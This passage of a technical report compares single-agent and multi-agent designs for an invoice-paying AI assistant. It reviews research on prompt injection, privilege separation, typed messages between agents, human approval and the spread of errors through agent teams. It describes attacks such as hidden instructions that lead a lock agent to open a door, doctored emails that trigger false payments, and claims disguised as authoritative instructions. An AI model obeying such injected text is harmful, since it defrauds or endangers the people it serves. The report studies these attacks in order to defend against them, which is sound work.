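2. **Try a few on Design A first.** A team cannot lose refusals that the single agent never made. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 1.4% of online fraud tasks at the first step. If Design A rarely refuses either, the office will have to rely on rules in the code whichever design it chooses.
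3. **Run every task through both designs.** Use the same model, tools, payee list and approval rule. Then repeat the test without the two rules, because they could stop a payment that the agents were willing to make and so hide a difference between the designs.
4. **Repeat each task several times.** The tasks that Ding and colleagues chose show why. Claude had refused all of them consistently, yet it did harm in more than a quarter when they ran the original instructions again.
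5. **Record the stage at which each run ended.** The four outcomes that Hagag and colleagues used are a good start. The office should add two more, for runs that a rule in the code blocked and for runs that failed without a refusal. GPT-4o completed at most one of 50 ordinary desktop tasks, so some of its low rates of harm there may reflect incompetence.

Recording only the first response would miss later refusals. In the phone study, agents sometimes began a harmful task and refused partway through, so refusals were much more common over the full run than in the first response. Yang and colleagues also advise stating exactly what an attack success rate counts, such as runs, messages or agents, and reporting performance on legitimate tasks separately.

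### How many tasks are enough

Running the same tasks through both designs makes the comparison more precise, because some tasks are harder to refuse than others. Let b be the share of tasks on which only Design B does harm, and c the share on which only Design A does. Tasks on which both designs do harm, or neither does, cancel out:

difference in harm rate = b − c

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the office needs about

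n = [1.96√(b + c) + 0.84√(b + c − (b − c)²)]² / (b − c)²

tasks. The values of b and c below are invented for illustration:

| Difference to detect | Only B does harm (b) | Only A does harm (c) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 22% | 2% | 45 |
| 10 points | 12% | 2% | 110 |
| 5 points | 6% | 1% | 220 |
| 2 points | 3% | 1% | 780 |

A test with 44 tasks, the size of Hagag and colleagues' desktop set, can therefore reliably detect only a very large difference. Repeating a task makes the result for that task more reliable, but 50 tasks run ten times each are not equivalent to 500 tasks. The office could count a task as harmful for a design if most of the design's runs on that task did harm, then apply the test to those per-task results.

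The office should decide how large a difference matters before it sees the results. If Design B is only slightly more convenient, a rise of five percentage points in successful fraud would probably be enough to reject it, so the office would need about 220 tasks to detect a rise of that size. Even if neither design does harm in n independent tasks, the true rate for each could be as high as about 3/n, which is 1% for 300 tasks.

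If Design B does worse, the office can use the stage where it failed to decide what to try next. If the supervisor passed on a request that Design A refused, the office could have the supervisor write a complete plan and judge it before delegating. If the payments specialist carried out a suspicious order, the office could attach the clerk's original request to every order. The office should then test the change on new tasks, since it may work only on the tasks that prompted it.

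## Limiting damage by constraining one agent or separating several

Testing can show how often a design does something harmful, but it can't guarantee that the design never will. So it is worth limiting how much harm an agent can do when it goes wrong. The office can constrain a single agent with rules, or divide the work so that no agent both reads strangers' emails and makes payments.

### The security case for separate agents

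The case for dividing the work rests on *least privilege*, the principle that each part of a system should have only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975. Few systems follow it well. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a 544-scenario test in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

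*Privilege separation* applies the principle by splitting one program into parts with different permissions. Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, describe how this works in OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. A monitor process keeps the special permissions. A separate process with almost none handles users who have not yet logged in, and OpenSSH confines it to an empty directory. This separation limited the damage from flaws found in earlier versions of the program, including some discovered only after the developers made the split.

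Protection against unknown flaws is especially valuable for agents because nobody can predict every email that might mislead one. If Design B's mail specialist has no credential for the payments tool, it cannot pay anyone, however persuasive the email is. This remains true even if the office changes the model or an attacker invents a new technique.

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, tested this idea on an email assistant. They split it into a reader, which saw the emails but could not send any, and an actor, which could send emails but saw only the reader's summary. Of 22,899 attack emails from an earlier Microsoft challenge, 649 had made a single GPT-5 mini agent send an unauthorized email. Cheng and Tsao tried those 649 on the other designs:

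| Design | Successful attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 649 | 100% |
| One agent, structured summaries | 92 | 14.2% |
| Reader and actor | 2 | 0.3% |
| Reader and actor, structured summaries | 0 | 0% |

The fall from 649 to 2 overstates the benefit of the second agent. Cheng and Tsao kept only the attacks that had beaten the single agent, so its attack success rate is 100% by definition. Some of those attacks would probably have failed on a second try. Cheng and Tsao also did not adapt the attacks to the new design or measure how well the pair did its ordinary work.

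The assistant's task was to summarize emails, and every attack aimed to make it send one. All 649 would have failed against a single agent without the sending tool. The experiment is good evidence for keeping dangerous tools away from an agent that reads outside content, but adding another agent is only one way to do that.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a second comparison, between a single unprotected agent and IsolateGPT, which has a central model assign subtasks to isolated specialists and flags tool calls outside the central model's plan. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against the single agent and 0.8% against IsolateGPT. But on ordinary two-tool tasks from another benchmark, IsolateGPT made 37.3% of the tool calls correctly, compared with 79.3% for the single agent, and took about three times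 as long.

### When the separation is only nominal

Giving specialists different tools achieves little if one agent can freely ask another to use them. Suppose Design B's supervisor passes on any request and the specialists obey it. Anyone who controls the supervisor can then reach

P(mail) ∪ P(records) ∪ P(payments)

where P is the set of actions that each specialist's permissions allow. This is exactly what Design A's agent can do. An attacker may not even need to control the supervisor, if it will pass on text from an email.

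Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a smart home. A user installed a search agent in which an outside developer had hidden instructions. The search agent had no access to the door lock, but it asked the lock agent to open the door, and the lock agent did. Instructions in retrieved content could start the same attack through a search agent with no hidden instructions. These case studies show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it would work.

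The lock agent's credential was valid throughout, but as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential does not establish which actions someone has authorized. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes looking for dangerous combinations of permissions across agents at the design stage.

Isolating the specialists does not help much if the supervisor reads the same untrusted text, so the supervisor is the most important part to examine. When Ji and colleagues fed IsolateGPT poisoned text from a database, attacks succeeded 43% to 55% of the time if the supervisor read it, but only 3% to 6% if a specialist did.

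### What makes a boundary real

Each specialist needs its own credential, and the payments software must reject every credential except the payments specialist's. If all the specialists use one company account, only their instructions prevent one specialist from taking actions reserved for another.

The messages between agents also need limits. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the agent that reads outside content can return only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can express a new instruction. In the paper's shopping assistant, the reading agent scored each product review from 0 to 10 on its relevance and on how strongly it supported the product. The buying agent saw the median scores instead of the reviews.

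Typed messages can still be false, and Jacob and colleagues exclude that problem from their guarantee. A type check would accept a false account number, so Design B's mail specialist should choose a supplier from the vendor list and let the payments software look up the account.

Some work does not fit into types. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, tested agents that fix software from bug reports, which an attacker could doctor. With strict separation, the agent making the repairs could learn nothing from the report. Hu and colleagues then allowed the reader to send hints of up to 100 characters:

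| Design (GPT-5.2) | Bugs fixed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Strict separation | 0% | 0% |
| Separation with short hints | 62.5% | 0% |

The hints restored all the lost performance, at about twice the single agent's cost. But when Hu and colleagues designed attacks specifically for the hints, 11 of 232 succeeded (4.7%). This defense is weaker than banning free text because it relies on a detector and assumes that a short message will rarely mislead a strong model.

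Checks outside the model can enforce rules across several agents. SEAgent, Ji and colleagues' own defense, records how information moves between agents and tools and compares each tool call with a set of rules. One rule blocks sensitive tools whenever an untrusted agent appears earlier in the path. This rule would stop the door attack even though a trusted agent made the final call. SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo to zero.

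Another SEAgent rule blocks any sensitive change that follows unfiltered outside content. The accounts payable assistant is supposed to pay suppliers in response to their emails, so the rule would stop every payment. SEAgent can ask a person instead of blocking the change, but then somebody would have to review every invoice.

A person approving a payment should see the clerk's original request beside the exact payee, sum and date, and the approval should work only once and only for that payment. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, included such single-use approvals in a set of controls that cut attack success from 98.3% to 7.7% but also blocked 11.1% of harmless tasks. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* recommends a similar lock that needs two keys, though it gives no protection if one supervisor can use both.

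### Constraining a single agent

Most of these controls also work on Design A. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege at five levels. Four of them work with a single agent: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what arguments the agent may give it, and how much data comes back. The fifth limits how much authority a sub-agent receives, so it requires more than one agent.

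**A list of permitted actions** is the simplest constraint. *Progent* (2025) describes software that checks both the name of a tool and its arguments before a call runs. Checking the arguments matters because a list that permits the payments tool by name alone would allow any payment.

**A plan fixed in advance** prevents an email from adding new steps if software enforces it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models with plans that served only as guidance. The attack success rate averaged 79.1%, compared with 90.6% for agents that chose each step as they went. CaMeL, which enforces its plans, stopped nearly all the attacks in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

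**A sandbox** is a closed environment with only the connections the work needs. It suits an agent that runs code, and Jing found that adding a sandbox reduced attack success from 30.8% to 7.7%. It is less useful for a payments agent, which has to change something outside the sandbox.

**Human approval** can stop a harmful action after other defences have failed, but tired reviewers approve actions they should not. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) add in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that even a careful reviewer may miss data hidden in an email with invisible characters. They expect reviewing to be fairly easy on a desktop and much harder through a voice assistant.

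### Removing one risky ability

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quick way to decide what to remove. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Design A has all three, because it reads strangers' emails, sees suppliers' bank details and schedules payments.

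The office could remove the untrustworthy inputs by accepting invoices only from verified senders, but this would add work for each new supplier. It could restrict the actions by having a person approve every payment, but this would take up much of the time the assistant saves. In Meta's example of an email assistant, limiting messages to trusted recipients is enough. Design A's payee list is arguably equivalent, but it would not stop an overpayment to a listed supplier.

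In Design B, each specialist can satisfy the rule even if the team breaks it, because free text between agents can still carry an attack from an email to a payment. Meta advises builders to check whether an attack can complete that path. It also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege.

### Six design patterns and what they cost

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. They describe six patterns that apply this principle to some degree, and the table adapts them to invoices:

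| Pattern | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed commands and never sees the results | It cannot read an invoice |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its tool calls before it opens the email | It cannot change course, and the sum may still be false |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each email and returns a restricted result | The work must split into independent items |
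| Dual LLM | A model without tools extracts values that the planner never sees | The planner cannot reason about those values |
| Code then execute | The agent writes a program that handles the invoice | The program must anticipate every case |
| Context minimization | The system deletes the clerk's wording after turning it into a query | Later steps lose any detail missing from the query |

Context minimization defends against malicious users, so it would not protect against a doctored invoice. Map-reduce and dual LLM use more than one model, which makes the distinction between a single constrained agent and a supervisor-and-specialist system less clear. However, the additional models only process text, so they are closer to tools than to specialists with their own permissions.

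Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue that these drawbacks exist but don't measure them, and may underestimate some. They expect a fixed plan to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because the contents of an email should rarely determine which actions the assistant takes. But when Hu and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it completed 30.9% of tasks, compared with 61.9% for an unprotected agent. They had reduced CaMeL's number of retries, but even with the original number it completed only about 35%. Hu and colleagues' own design, with hints of up to 200 characters, completed 62.9% of tasks and let through 0.1% of attacks, although its success on the Slack tasks fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

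### Measuring the permissions a safeguard leaves open

A low attack success rate does not prove that a safeguard is strict. The model may simply have ignored the attack, so that the safeguard never had to block anything. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, avoid this problem by presenting safeguards directly with tool calls that a task does not need. They weight each call by the harm it could do:

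leakage = weight of unnecessary calls allowed / weight of all unnecessary calls tested

A reversible read or draft has a weight of 1, a reversible action that affects someone else 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user 9, and an irreversible action that affects a third party or money 27. Suppose the office tests Design A with three unnecessary calls: reading an unrelated email (1), paying an unlisted account (27) and paying a listed supplier the wrong sum (27). The payee list blocks only the payment to the unlisted account, so

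leakage = (1 + 27) / (1 + 27 + 27) = 28/55 ≈ 51%

If the payments software also compared each sum with a purchase order, leakage would fall to 1/55, or about 2%. The weights are judgments, and an office could choose its own.

Sharma and colleagues generated 10,471 tests from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks and used them to evaluate five safeguards. Two of the safeguards had almost the same leakage (within 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1), but their task completion differed by 37 percentage points. A stricter safeguard therefore does not always reduce task completion more.

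One task was to raise a rent payment to 1,200. The rules from *Progent* allowed the correct change and three wrong amounts, while CaMeL refused all four. A safeguard in which a model judged each call based on the user's request allowed only the correct amount. One task cannot rank the safeguards, but it shows that a safeguard can fail by allowing wrong changes or by blocking correct ones.

### The worst each compromised part could do

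The table below compares Design A with the two forms of Design B. All three have the $5,000 approval rule, read-only mail and records tools, and payments software that takes account numbers from the payee list.

If the separation in Design B is nominal, its agents exchange free text and the payments specialist carries out any instruction from the supervisor. Under enforced separation, each specialist has its own credential and returns only typed values. Ordinary code starts a new mail specialist for each email and stores the one invoice that specialist reports. The payments software accepts only one payment per stored invoice, and only for the stored payee and amount.

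| Compromised part | Design A | Design B, nominal separation | Design B, enforced separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that reads emails | Repeated false payments of up to $5,000 each | The same, through the supervisor | One false payment of up to $5,000 per email |
| Agent that reads vendor records | The same, because it is the same agent | The same, through the supervisor | A wrong answer about a supplier |
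| Supervisor | No such part | Repeated false payments of up to $5,000 each | Missed or badly timed payments |
| Agent that makes payments | The same, because it is the same agent | Repeated false payments of up to $5,000 each | Missed or badly timed payments |
| Payments software | Any payment to anyone | Any payment to anyone | Any payment to anyone |

In every row except the last, false payments can go only to listed payees, so an attacker would have to control one of their accounts to profit. An attacker who also misled the human approver could exceed $5,000 in any of the three.

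Nominal separation leaves the worst case as bad as in Design A and adds a supervisor that could cause it. Enforced separation is much better, but the office could get most of the same benefit from Design A by starting a new copy for each email and having the payments software accept only one payment from each copy. A doctored email could then cause one false payment of up to $5,000, as in Design B with enforced separation. In either design, a check against purchase orders would stop most of those payments.

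Ji and colleagues' tests come closest to comparing a constrained single agent with enforced separation. On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against a single agent under SEAgent's rules, while 0.8% succeeded against IsolateGPT. On the ordinary two-tool tasks, the single agent with SEAgent made 71.3% of the tool calls correctly, compared with 37.3% for IsolateGPT. These results favor constraining one agent with good rules, but they don't settle the question, because SEAgent is Ji and colleagues' own system, IsolateGPT is only one way to separate agents, and the office would have to change SEAgent's rules before it could pay any invoices.

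Separation probably has a clearer advantage where no simple rule can identify the harm. Suppose the assistant also answered suppliers' questions by email. Software can compare a sum with a purchase order, but it cannot reliably tell whether a reply reveals a competitor's confidential price. Keeping the contracts away from the agent that emails suppliers would prevent that leak, but that agent could no longer answer questions about a contract.

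## Measuring how an error spreads between agents

Narrow permissions limit what a misled agent can do, but they do not stop it from passing on a mistake. If Design B's mail specialist reads the $3,200 invoice as $4,200, neither a type check nor the approval rule would catch the error, because the wrong amount is still a number below $5,000. Whether the firm overpays depends on what the supervisor and the payments specialist do with the wrong amount.

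The amplification figures of 17.2 and 4.4 measure extra computation, so answering this takes an experiment with a planted error.

### The injection experiment

The office could run the experiment like this:

1. Choose an invoice with a known correct payment, run the assistant on it and save every message.
2. Run it again with the same model, tools and settings, but change $3,200 to $4,200 in the mail specialist's report.
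3. Record which of the later agents adopt the wrong sum, and what the assistant finally pays.
4. Repeat both runs many times, because a model's behaviour varies. Then plant the error at a different agent.

The third step needs a definition of adoption. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted an error if its output states the error or depends on it. By this definition, a payments specialist that schedules a payment of $4,200 has adopted the wrong sum, but a supervisor that points out that $4,200 conflicts with the purchase order has not adopted it.

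The runs without the error matter because the assistant will sometimes fail anyway. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, allow for this with a robustness score:

robustness = tasks still solved with the fault / tasks solved without it

If the assistant pays 90 of 100 invoices correctly without the planted error, and 63 of those 90 correctly with it, its robustness is 70%.

Adoption is also worth recording separately from the final result. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages between agents in a study of more than 29,000 runs. In 1,457 runs, the disruption affected a later agent but the team still completed the task. Runs that failed without any immediate sign of trouble made up 20.7% of the failures with complete records, and 76.2% of the failures in which part of a message had gone missing. An agent can easily continue with an incomplete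 message if what remains still makes sense.

### One error in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted one error in teams built with six software frameworks. It was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and they gave it to the first agent or, in a star, the supervisor. They then measured the share of agents that adopted it, which they call the infection rate:

| Framework | Topology | Agents | Final infection rate |
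|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The error moved down the chains one agent at a time, and in a star it spread quickly to the specialists once the supervisor had adopted it. In the meshes, it reached nearly every agent within three messages. Adding a reviewer agent did not reliably stop the error.

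In the two stars, how far an error spread depended greatly on where it started. An error planted at the supervisor infected the whole team in both, while one planted at a specialist produced an infection rate of only 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct over time. When they intervened at step 2, the agents had produced an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, compared with 3.9 at step 6. But this measure counts the contaminated work produced before the correction, so it would be higher for later corrections even if they worked perfectly.

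### An equation for adoption

Xie and colleagues model the spread much as an epidemiologist might model a disease:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t))fᵢ(t)

fᵢ(t) = 1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))

The symbols are:

- **sᵢ(t)** is the probability that agent i has adopted the error at round t.
- **δ** is the recovery rate, the probability that an agent drops the error in a given round.
- **fᵢ(t)** is the probability that an agent without the error picks it up in this round.
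- **β** is the transmission rate, the probability that an agent picks up the error in one round from one infected agent that it reads.
- **aᵢⱼ** is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output and 0 if it does not.
- **∏ⱼ** means multiplying the terms for all the other agents j.

The first part of the equation covers agents that already have the error and keep it, and the second covers agents that adopt it. Each term in the product is the probability that agent j fails to pass the error to agent i. Multiplying these terms gives the probability that every other agent fails, and subtracting that product from 1 gives the probability that at least one succeeds. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which may be wrong when all the agents run on the same model.

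To estimate β and δ, Xie and colleagues ran teams of five agents for five rounds and tracked a random codeword. For a star, the best fit was β = 0.67 and δ = 0. If the supervisor is certainly infected, a specialist that reads only the supervisor adopts the codeword with probability

s(1) = 0.67

s(2) = 0.67 + (1 − 0.67) × 0.67 ≈ 0.89

After t rounds the probability is 1 − 0.33ᵗ, or 96% after three rounds. In a team the size of Design B, with a supervisor and three specialists, the expected infection rate after two rounds would be (1 + 3 × 0.89) / 4 ≈ 92%.

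The value of 0.67 should not be applied directly to a wrong invoice. A codeword has no meaning, so the test measured how often agents copied text, not how often they believed a false statement. The good fit is also weak evidence for the equation, which has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only four points per curve. The best value of β ranged from 0.37 for a mesh to 0.92 for a chain, but it should have stayed about the same if aᵢⱼ fully captured the effect of topology.

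### When the equation predicts growth

The equation also gives a condition for an error to spread from a small start. Early on, every sⱼ is small. The factor (1 − sᵢ) is then close to 1, and multiplying out the product leaves approximately

fᵢ(t) ≈ β Σⱼ aᵢⱼsⱼ(t)

Let **s** be the list of all the agents' probabilities, A the table of the aᵢⱼ values and I the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Then

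**s**(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]**s**(t)

Repeated multiplication by A eventually scales a typical list by a fixed factor each time. This factor is the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A). Each round therefore multiplies the error by about 1 − δ + βρ(A) in the long run, and the error grows if this is greater than 1:

βρ(A) > δ

In a star with n specialists, ρ(A) = √n, which is about 1.73 for Design B. With β = 0.67 and δ = 0, the condition is 1.16 > 0, so the equation predicts growth.

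This condition can miss an error that spreads down a one-way chain. Each multiplication by A moves the error one agent down the chain, until it passes the last agent and nothing remains, so ρ(A) = 0. The condition then becomes 0 > δ, which is never true, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents in Xie and colleagues' chain.

The full equation has no trouble with this result, because an error can reach everyone in a chain without growing in the long run. If each agent passes it to the next with probability 0.92, the expected infection rate in a chain of four is

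(1 + 0.92 + 0.92² + 0.92³) / 4 ≈ 89%

This matches the 89.2% observed in LangChain, although the match may be partly luck. LangChain's agents could read all earlier output, not just the previous agent's, and the same calculation does not explain MetaGPT's 100%.

The condition can also give a false alarm. With Xie and colleagues' strictest defence turned on in LangGraph, βρ(A) − δ was still 0.07, so the condition predicted growth, but growth was so slow that the final infection rate was 4%. Agent teams usually run for a few rounds, so how fast an error spreads matters more than whether it would eventually grow. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic, not a calibrated prediction.

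### One transmission rate cannot describe a star

The equation uses the same β for a supervisor's orders and a specialist's reports. If it were right, an error at a specialist would soon reach the supervisor and then everyone else. With β = 0.67 and no recovery, the equation predicts the following for a team of four when the error starts at one specialist:

| Round | Supervisor | Each other specialist | Whole team |
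|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 98% | 78% | 88% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 97% | 99% |

The observed rates of 9.7% and 15.9% are far lower, below even the 25% that one infected specialist in a team of four would contribute alone. If these figures are average shares of agents, the chosen specialist must often have left the error out of its output or not run at all. In LangGraph, a specialist runs only if the supervisor selects it.

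Lowering β for the whole team would not solve the problem, because errors planted at the supervisor infected every agent. Xie and colleagues attribute the gap between the supervisor and the specialists to the supervisor's central position in the matrix A. However, in a team this size, the linear version of their model gives a supervisor only √3 ≈ 1.7 times the influence of a specialist, while the observed ratios were 10.3 in LangGraph and 6.3 in CrewAI.

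A better model would assume that agents accept errors more often in orders from the supervisor than in reports to it, which would fit their training to obey orders but treat reports as information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the supervisor accepts a wrong amount from a specialist 20% of the time, and the payments specialist accepts a wrong amount from the supervisor 95% of the time. An error that starts with the mail specialist would then reach the payment in 0.20 × 0.95 = 19% of runs, compared with 95% for an error that starts with the supervisor.

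### Errors planted in an agent's instructions

Another weakness of the infection rates in the six frameworks is that they probably overstate how far an ordinary misreading would spread. Xie and colleagues planted the error in an agent's system instructions, the standing text that tells the agent how to do its job. This is a reasonable way to make sure the error starts spreading, but developers build agents to follow these instructions, so an agent that repeated the notice was doing what it should.

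Their attack tests support this. They put a false claim in a message and measured how often the claim reached the team's final output. A claim that was simply stated rarely got that far. The main exception was MetaGPT on maths problems, at 46.7%. When the attacker made the claim look like an authoritative instruction or a response to a security threat, the rate rose to between 77% and 100% in five frameworks, and to between 32% and 52% in CrewAI. A plain mistake by the mail specialist is closer to the simply stated claim, and a doctored invoice is closer to the disguised one.

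A more capable model may follow a bad instruction more faithfully. Jia and colleagues told a checking agent to trust another agent's answers without checking them, then planted errors in those answers. The agents' robustness as a team was 6.3% with GPT-5 and 70.6% with DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model that often ignored the instruction and checked anyway. An office that tells its supervisor agent to rely on specialists' reports could therefore lose much of the supervisor's value as a check.

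### Checking each claim before it travels

Xie and colleagues tested a defence that sits between the agents and leaves the topology unchanged. It divides each message into separate claims and keeps a lineage graph, a record of where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. It then compares every new claim with those it has already confirmed:

- If the confirmed claims support it, the claim goes through.
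- If they contradict it, the defence returns the message to its author with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite.
- If they do neither, the claim is uncertain. Depending on the setting, the defence labels it as unverified or checks it against a knowledge base.

The fastest setting never checks uncertain claims, the balanced one checks those from influential agents such as a supervisor, and the strict one checks them all. An agent gets a limited number of rewrites. If it uses them all, the defence removes the contradicted claim so that the team can continue.

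The table gives averages over three frameworks and three kinds of injected message. The second column counts only outputs that were usable and free of the error.

| Defence | Error kept out | Usable and error kept out | Time per safe output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own messages | 32% | 32% | 92 s |
| Filter that replaces whole messages | 79% | 11% | 99 s |
| Lineage graph, fastest | 89% | 88% | 150 s |
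| Lineage graph, balanced | 93% | 91% | 180 s |
| Lineage graph, strict | 94% | 93% | 218 s |

The filter kept the error out mostly by stopping the team from finishing. The lineage graph did much better because it could remove one claim and keep the rest of the message. The graph also slowed the team considerably. In a related test, an undefended run took about 41 seconds. The strict setting used 2.7 times as many tokens per safe output as the fastest setting, for a gain of only five percentage points.

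Some results were weaker than the averages. In LangGraph, the fastest setting kept out only 58% of errors presented as authoritative instructions. When Xie and colleagues left the checks on but turned off blocking, the defence kept out only 3% of errors, about the same as no defence.

In Design B, confirmed claims could come from the vendor records and purchase orders. If a purchase order listed the sum as $3,200, the defence could reject $4,200 before it reached the payments specialist. Without a trusted record of the sum, the defence could only class $4,200 as uncertain, and its fastest setting would let the figure through with a label.

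### Predicting spread from each agent's response

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, predict the effect of an error without a growth threshold. They run a team with and without a planted error, then score from 0 to 1 how much the content of each agent's input and output changes. From these pairs of scores, they estimate how much each agent's output changes when its input changes. They then combine these estimates along every route from the error to the final output.

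Suppose the mail specialist passes on 90% of a change, the supervisor 80% and the payments specialist all of it. The predicted change in the payment is 0.9 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 72% of the original. If the error can also travel by another route, its contribution is added. In matrix form, the prediction is

ŷ = C(I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ)MB**z**

Here **z** is the planted change and B describes how it enters the agents' inputs. M contains the agents' responses, W describes how a change passes across one message and through the agent that receives it, and C selects the final output. L is the number of messages in the longest route. Yu and colleagues count each call to an agent separately, so even a team with loops has a finite number of routes. The sum therefore works for a one-way chain, where the growth condition failed.

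The test used three Qwen models and questions that require combining facts from several documents. The predicted and observed sensitivity of different set-ups had an average rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means the prediction puts the set-ups in exactly the right order. A direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted change without accounting for the agents in between, achieved 0.47.

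The method was much better at ranking than at predicting size. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. The model that scored the changes also received information about the planted errors, which may have affected the scores even though it was instructed to disregard that information. The method predicts how much the content changes, not the probability of a wrong answer. An office could use the method to find the most sensitive arrangement, but not to estimate how many invoices it would pay incorrectly.

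Yu and colleagues also measured accuracy directly in six workflows: a chain, a parallel vote, a debate, a hierarchy, a feedback loop and a mesh. When they planted a factual error in the input that the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent received the error, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The loss varied by workflow. With the smaller Qwen2.5 model, the shared error reduced accuracy from 38% to 8% in the mesh but only from 34% to 28% in the feedback loop.

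The finding that an error at one agent causes a small loss may not apply to Design B. A system can tolerate one misinformed agent more easily if others have read the correct source. In Design B, only the mail specialist reads the invoice and every other agent relies on its account, so its mistake is closer to an error in the shared input.

The study also included three single-agent set-ups. Each answered in one call without tools, and Yu and colleagues did not match the single agents' token use to the teams'. A difference in losses between the single agents and the teams could therefore come from the amount of computation rather than the number of agents.

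### Later agents can remove errors

Errors can decrease as work passes from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, with each agent revising the earlier answers. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 for hallucination, meaning unsupported or false claims. In three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

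They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. Later agents corrected 35.2% of the claims and made another 19.4% less wrong. Errors persisted in 21.3% and got worse in 7.3%. The agents also deleted 11.4% of claims and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been correct. The chain produced fewer unsupported claims, but its factual accuracy fell slightly from 0.789 to 0.769, compared with 0.792 for a single agent.

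The fall in hallucination is also partly due to the choice of models. GPT-5.3 seems to have always gone first in the main experiment and Llama 3 70B always third, because GPT-5.3's average score equals the first agent's and Llama's matches the third agent's to six decimal places. When Jamshidi and colleagues put GPT-5.3 last, it scored 0.326 to 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when it went first. Revising earlier answers therefore probably accounts for only part of the drop from 0.422 to 0.272.

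### Conflicting evidence on hierarchies

Hierarchies coped well with faulty agents in an earlier study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), in which researchers added mistakes to agents' responses in six systems. Performance dropped by 5.5% in hierarchies, compared with 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two structures. Adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages, and letting agents challenge each other, recovered up to 96.4% of the errors. In these hierarchies, one agent directed two others that also talked to each other. Design B's specialists cannot talk to each other, so they have fewer chances to catch each other's mistakes.

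Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they dropped, delayed or altered messages, a hierarchy of one supervisor and one worker completed only 3.2% of tasks and a chain completed 3.3%. Their "flat" arrangement, a chain with an extra route that took the worker's evidence straight to the final decision-maker, completed 53.0%.

The flat arrangement had a built-in advantage, because its extra route carried a copy of the evidence from before the fault. When a fault destroyed the worker's final report, this copy raised the success rate by about 66 percentage points. When a fault destroyed the original order to the worker or the result of a tool call, the flat arrangement's success rate was less than one point higher. The experiment is therefore strong evidence for having a second route to the facts, but weak evidence against supervisors, since a supervisor that could read the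 worker's evidence directly might have done just as well.

Jia and colleagues found a similar benefit from checking in a loop. They planted 15 kinds of fault in three existing systems. When the fault was an unworkable plan, robustness fell as low as 43.8% in MetaGPT, which passes work from one agent to the next. It stayed above 89% in Table-Critic, where a judge can send an answer back for correction. But MetaGPT was writing code and Table-Critic was answering questions about tables, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also cautions that these were synthetic faults in only three architectures, which is not enough evidence to prefer loops in general.

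### When a supervisor filters errors and when it broadcasts them

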